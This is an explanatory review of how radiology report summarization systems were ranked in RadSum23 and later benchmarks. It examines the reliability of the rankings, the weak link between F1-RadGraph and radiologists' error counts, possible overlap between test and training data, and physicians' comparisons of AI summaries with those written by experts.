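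The Stanford Findings were also about 20 words longer on average, so Nicolson and colleagues guessed that the Impressions would be longer too and adjusted one of their models to favor longer text. A mild adjustment left its Stanford score at 20.3, and a strong one, combined with a ban on repeated phrases, lowered it to 17.6. The scoring may also explain part of the fall, since the model F1-RadGraph uses is somewhat less accurate on Stanford reports.

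Alpaca was an exception, scoring 20.83 on its own in Boston and 34.20 at Stanford, high enough for fifth place there. Wang and colleagues attributed its uneven results to sensitivity to the prompt. But Alpaca was also the only one of their models they had not trained on Boston reports, so some of the drop in the other systems' scores may reflect how closely they had learned one hospital's way of writing.

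### How far to trust the ranking

Only 0.34 points separate first and second place on the Stanford reports. Delbrouck and colleagues give no confidence intervals to show how much the scores might change with a different sample. As a rough guide, suppose individual reports' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of an average over 1,000 reports would then be 30 / √1,000, or about 0.95. The standard error of the difference between two systems would be smaller if they tended to do well on the same reports, but would still exceed 0.34 unless their scores were almost perfectly correlated.

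The top two teams also changed places between test sets. Utsa-nlp beat ku-dmis-msra by 51.84 to 50.96 on the public chest X-ray set, and shs-nlp by 35.25 to 34.93 on the public MIMIC-III set. Lower in the ranking, knowlab finished 0.02 points ahead of nav-nlp on the hidden MIMIC-III set. Both of those teams had trained the base version of BART on the same data, and their scores with it differed by 0.15 points.

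Multiple submissions make small gaps even harder to interpret. The 11 teams made 112 submissions, about ten each on average, and several of their papers report hidden-set scores for more than one system. Nicolson and colleagues report seven, from 16.5 to 23.9, and entered the highest in the comparison with other teams. The best of several scores tends to include some luck, and more submissions give a team more chances to get lucky.

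The ranking also depends on which score is used. On the Stanford data, utsa-nlp had the highest ROUGE-L and ku-dmis-msra led on the other four scores. Iuteam1 was one place above CSIRO on F1-RadGraph (27.35 to 23.86) but far below it on F1-CheXbert (40.28 to 53.46). In the MIMIC-III track, elirf came last on F1-RadGraph but second on BLEU.

The larger gaps are more reliable. On the Stanford data, more than six points separate fourth place from fifth, and the same top four teams also hold the first four places on every other score. The MIMIC-III track has no such gap, since only 4.4 points separate first place from last.

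## Do high scores mean that a summary is correct?

High scores don't reliably mean that a summary is correct. F1-RadGraph rewards matching medical terms, so a summary that puts fluid on the wrong side of the chest can score 75%, and a correct one in different words can score zero. Researchers later compared the score with radiologists' error counts on chest X-ray reports and found no significant link.

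### Errors the teams found

The San Antonio team, Wang and colleagues, describe a case in which the reference impression was "no radiographic findings to suggest pneumonia" and their system wrote "no acute cardiopulmonary process". The F1-RadGraph score was zero, even though the system's phrase means that the heart and lungs show no new disease, which rules out pneumonia too. The team still counted this as a weakness of the system, which tended to use the same phrase when a scan showed nothing wrong. That criticism is fair, because a doctor who orders an X-ray to check for pneumonia would like the answer to mention it. But a completely wrong summary would also score zero.

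Karn and colleagues at Siemens saw the same problem with MRI. Their system wrote "normal mri of the cervical spine" where the radiologist had written "negative study". The two phrases have no words in common, so the system's summary scores zero on both ROUGE and F1-RadGraph. Many of the system's low scores came from reports like this one, with no abnormality to describe.

The score can be more useful when there is an abnormality. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the reference described a hazy area behind the heart that could be pneumonia or a collapsed part of the lung. A model trained on clinical text wrote "unchanged left lower lobe opacity, likely atelectasis, though pneumonia not excluded" and scored 30.76. A general model wrote "no change in left lower lobe opacity" and scored zero. The scores rank the two summaries correctly, since only the first gives the possible causes,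 but 30.76 looks low for a summary so close in meaning to the reference.

A summary can also score well when the Findings contain almost no information. In one case they contained little more than a note that two views of the chest had been taken, and the team's impression still scored 42.30, close to the winning average on the Stanford reports. Wang and colleagues credit their retrieval step, which finds a study with similar images. But the system was working from that other study's report, so its matches with the reference were educated guesses.

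Part of the problem is the reference impressions. Trienes, Youssef and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization*, had experts mark 11 types of error in the output of four systems. Depending on the system, up to 52% of the summaries left out something in the radiologist's impression, and up to 57% added something not in it. The researchers suspect that the reports alone cannot explain some of the radiologists' choices. In MIMIC-CXR they found passages in the Impressions with no basis in the rest of the report. They also found reports with identical Findings but different Impressions, and a system that writes the same summary for identical Findings cannot match both.

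### Evidence for and against F1-RadGraph

The argument for F1-RadGraph is that researchers can calculate it for any type of scan and body part, and that it ignores words with no medical content. Chen and colleagues offered only two pieces of evidence for it, one radiologist's subjective check on the new scan types and the agreement between its results and ROUGE. That agreement is weak support, because a factual score is meant to catch errors that ROUGE misses.

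*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provided a stronger test. It used 208 sets of Findings or Impressions from chest X-ray reports, with three AI-written versions of each. Radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in all 624 versions, and the researchers compared those counts with the automatic scores using Kendall's τ, which is calculated from pairs of texts. It is −1 if the higher-scoring text always has fewer errors, 0 if there is no link, and +1 if the higher-scoring text always has more errors.

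| Score | τ with significant errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183 | −0.246 to −0.122 |
| SRR-BERT | −0.133 | −0.193 to −0.071 |
| RadCliQ | −0.107 | −0.160 to −0.052 |
| RadEvalBERTScore | −0.076 | −0.131 to −0.017 |
| ROUGE | −0.038 | −0.091 to 0.017 |
| BERTScore | −0.027 | −0.085 to 0.032 |
| F1-RadGraph | −0.011 | −0.068 to 0.048 |
| BLEU | 0.034 | −0.020 to 0.086 |
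| F1-CheXbert | 0.074 | 0.012 to 0.137 |

GREEN uses a language model that reads both texts and lists the errors. SRR-BERT labels 55 conditions instead of CheXbert's 14. RadCliQ combines F1-RadGraph with three other scores, with weights fitted to radiologists' error counts. RadEvalBERTScore is BERTScore with a language model trained on radiology reports.

If there were no ties, GREEN's result would mean that the text with the higher score had fewer errors in about 59% of pairs. For F1-RadGraph, the figure would be 51%, about the same as chance. Texts with higher F1-CheXbert scores tended to have slightly more errors.

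These figures mix easy and difficult patients. A competition compares systems on the same reports, so a fairer test compares only the three versions of the same text. On that test, GREEN still came first (−0.195), followed by BERTScore (−0.160) and BLEU (−0.153). For Impressions alone, BERTScore came first and ROUGE second. F1-RadGraph was not in the top three in either comparison. No score was significantly linked to errors of location, such as naming the wrong side.

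The test is limited because the AI systems wrote these texts from X-rays instead of summarizing Findings, only 60 of the 208 originals were Impressions, and none came from CT or MRI. The researchers also had a stake in the result. Delbrouck, who co-wrote *RadEval*, also co-wrote the papers on F1-RadGraph and GREEN. Langlotz co-wrote those two papers and the one on RadCliQ. Their involvement makes the poor result for F1-RadGraph more credible, but a group that did not help to create GREEN needs to confirm its lead.

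### Test reports in the training data

If the test reports were in a model's training text, the model may score well by partly reproducing the radiologist's impression from that text instead of summarizing the Findings. Researchers call this overlap data leakage.

RadBloomz, which won the MIMIC-III track, may have been trained on some of the test reports. Its MIMIC-IV training reports came from the same Boston hospital as the test reports, and any test report among them would have included its reference summary. Karn and colleagues mention no step that removed such reports.

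RadBloomz's drop in score from the Boston to the Stanford chest X-rays was only the fourth-largest of the seven teams. This is slight evidence against serious leakage, because a system that had memorized Boston answers would probably have dropped more than the others. The same check isn't possible on the MIMIC-III track, where all the reports came from Boston.

The evidence is stronger for Wang and colleagues, who came second in both tracks. They built much of their system on Clinical-T5. Two models have that name, and both were trained on MIMIC-III text. Chen and colleagues had excluded Clinical-T5, among other models, because its training text included the test reports. This doesn't show how much Wang's team gained from the overlap, if anything.

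In the RadAdapt study, Van Veen and colleagues had the same worry about Clinical-T5, so they also tested it on 10,721 abdominal ultrasound reports from Stanford. It scored 29.7 on F1-RadGraph there, compared with 26.2 for the ordinary T5. That lead of 3.5 points was at least as large as its lead on the MIMIC-III reports, which was 3.0. Since the Stanford reports came from a hospital outside the training data, leakage is unlikely to explain most of the advantage.

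### What doctors thought of the summaries

The RadAdapt researchers, who include Langlotz and Delbrouck, also asked three radiologists to judge their best model. Each read 20 generated impressions of head CT scans next to the reference impressions and answered three questions:

- Does it capture the critical information?
- Is it factually correct?
- Is it coherent?

The possible answers were 0 ("no"), 5 ("somewhat") and 10 ("yes"). The model did best on coherence and generally well on the other two questions. But the study was small, and the radiologists did not rate the human impressions in the same way, so it is hard to say how good the model's scores are.

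In one case they commented on, the radiologist had noted a faint dark area in the left frontal lobe and said there were no earlier scans to compare it with. But the model wrote that the area was "consistent with prior studies". A doctor could take this to mean that the abnormality was old and stable. Most of the medical terms in the two texts match, so the mistake would barely lower an automatic score.

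These radiologists found facts in some reference impressions that were not in the Findings. A system that guesses such facts well scores higher than one that never guesses, although a hospital would prefer the system that never guesses.

Later that year, many of the same researchers, again including Langlotz and Delbrouck, compared AI summaries directly with human ones in a larger study. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) tested eight language models on radiology reports, patients' questions, doctors' progress notes and doctor-patient conversations. Two of the three radiology datasets were the RadSum23 versions of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-CXR. The best model was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with examples of good summaries in its instructions.

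Ten physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with the experts' on the first three tasks. Five radiologists judged the radiology reports, and five hospital doctors judged the other two tasks. Each saw 100 pairs per task, without knowing which summary was GPT-4's, and judged which was more complete, had fewer false statements and had less unimportant information. Overall, they rated the two equal in 45% of cases, preferred the model's in 36% and the expert's in 19%.

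Radiologists compared the model's summaries of radiology reports with those of human experts, on a scale from −10 (expert much better) to 10 (model much better). The model averaged 2.8 for completeness, 1.7 for correctness and 0.0 for conciseness, and the first two results were statistically significant. Individual radiologists' averages for completeness ranged from 0.8 to 4.7. In one example, the human expert confused left and right, a mistake the model didn't make.

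The researchers also counted three kinds of fabricated information across the tasks:

| | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misread something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changed a fact | 2% | 4% |
| Added something that the input does not support | 5% | 12% |

The last row may be unfair to the radiologists. They could see the images when they wrote their impressions and often knew about the patient, while the judges compared the summaries with the input text, so some details that looked invented may have been true. The judges were also told to ignore comparisons with earlier scans and recommendations for further ones, although these can matter a great deal to the doctor who ordered the scan. The study shows that GPT-4 could summarize a given text at least as well as the experts, but not that its impressions were better for patients.

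Van Veen and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.2, between four automatic scores and the physicians' judgments. F1-RadGraph was not among the four. The scores measure how similar a model's summary is to the expert's, whereas the physicians judged which of the two was better, so the correlation does not directly test whether better summaries get higher scores. If a model's summary improves on the expert's, the changes lower its score. On MIMIC-III reports, GPT-4 had a ROUGE-L of 34.5, below the 38.7 of the much smaller RadAdapt model, although GPT-4 was well ahead on MIMIC-CXR.

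Both papers argue that researchers need doctors' judgments as well as automatic scores. The RadAdapt paper recommends reader studies for any evaluation of report summaries, and the later paper calls human evaluation essential for judging whether a new method is fit for clinical use. Langlotz made these statements jointly with his coauthors.

### What later benchmarks changed

In 2024, Langlotz and Delbrouck helped run two new shared tasks at BioNLP. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes both. In RRG24, systems wrote both the Findings and the Impression from chest X-rays. In "Discharge Me!", systems wrote two sections of the summary a hospital prepares when a patient leaves: an account of the stay and instructions for the patient.

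RRG24 drew 201 submissions from eight teams. Stanford AIMI's *Shared task on Large-Scale Radiology Report Generation* (2024) lists five collections of training data, including MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert. The organizers kept the five scores from RadSum23 but ranked the teams by the average of all five instead of by F1-RadGraph alone.

CSIRO, seventh of eight on the Stanford reports in 2023, won both parts of RRG24 with a system that again used RadGraph as a training reward. For the Findings, it averaged 35.56 and the MAIRA team 35.08. Without F1-RadGraph, MAIRA would have led by 37.48 to 37.28, so CSIRO's first place there depended on the score it had trained on. For the Impression, CSIRO would have won either way. The organizers also compared the top two teams using GREEN, and CSIRO again scored higher, 36.9 to 35.2. This makes it less likely that its system had merely learned to raise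 one score. Even so, Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the scores in RRG24 may be a poor measure of how useful the systems would be in practice.

"Discharge Me!" added a review by clinicians. Sixteen teams took part, and the leaderboard ranked them by eight automatic scores, which did not include F1-RadGraph. Six clinicians then reviewed samples from the top six teams, with three clinicians assigned to each team. They rated completeness, correctness and, for the account of the hospital stay, readability. They also compared each text as a whole with the human-written version.

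The clinicians' overall ranking of the six teams matched the automatic one exactly. This is the best evidence for automatic scores among these benchmarks, though it concerns a different kind of document and teams that differed widely in quality. The order did not hold for each section separately, with the team aehrc coming first for the patient instructions and last for the account of the stay. Pairs of clinicians often agreed poorly. On the comparison with the human-written text, no team averaged above 2.63 out of 5 for either section.

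The organizers also tried to limit cheating, since the test answers were available to the teams. They released a second test set close to the deadline and scored only a hidden selection of 250 cases. They admitted that this still depended on the teams following the rules.

The ReXrank challenge, run mainly from Harvard, used a private test set that teams could not have trained on. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models on 10,000 chest X-ray studies from 67 American sites. The models wrote only the Findings section. The challenge closed in March 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

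A score pooled across normal and abnormal studies can hide poor performance on the abnormal ones. The highest share of reports any model wrote without a significant error was 92% for normal studies and 43% for abnormal ones. MoERad-IU had the highest overall RadGraph score, 0.247 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did very well on normal studies but ranked only 13th on abnormal ones by FineRadScore, which uses a language model to check a report line by line. A hospital that chose a system by its RadGraph score could therefore have picked one that was good mainly at describing healthy chests. RadSum23 did not publish separate results for normal and abnormal studies.

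Researchers still use the older scores. In *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical model extra training on Boston chest X-ray reports and tested it on reports from Indiana University. Their largest model reached 0.636 on ROUGE-L and 0.566 on RadGraph-F1, compared with 0.607 and 0.550 for a general model of the same size. At that size, clinical training without the extra radiology step raised ROUGE-L but lowered RadGraph-F1 from 0.550 to 0.543. The researchers took the overall rise in RadGraph-F1 as a sign of greater clinical accuracy, but they used only automatic scores and did not ask radiologists to check the summaries.
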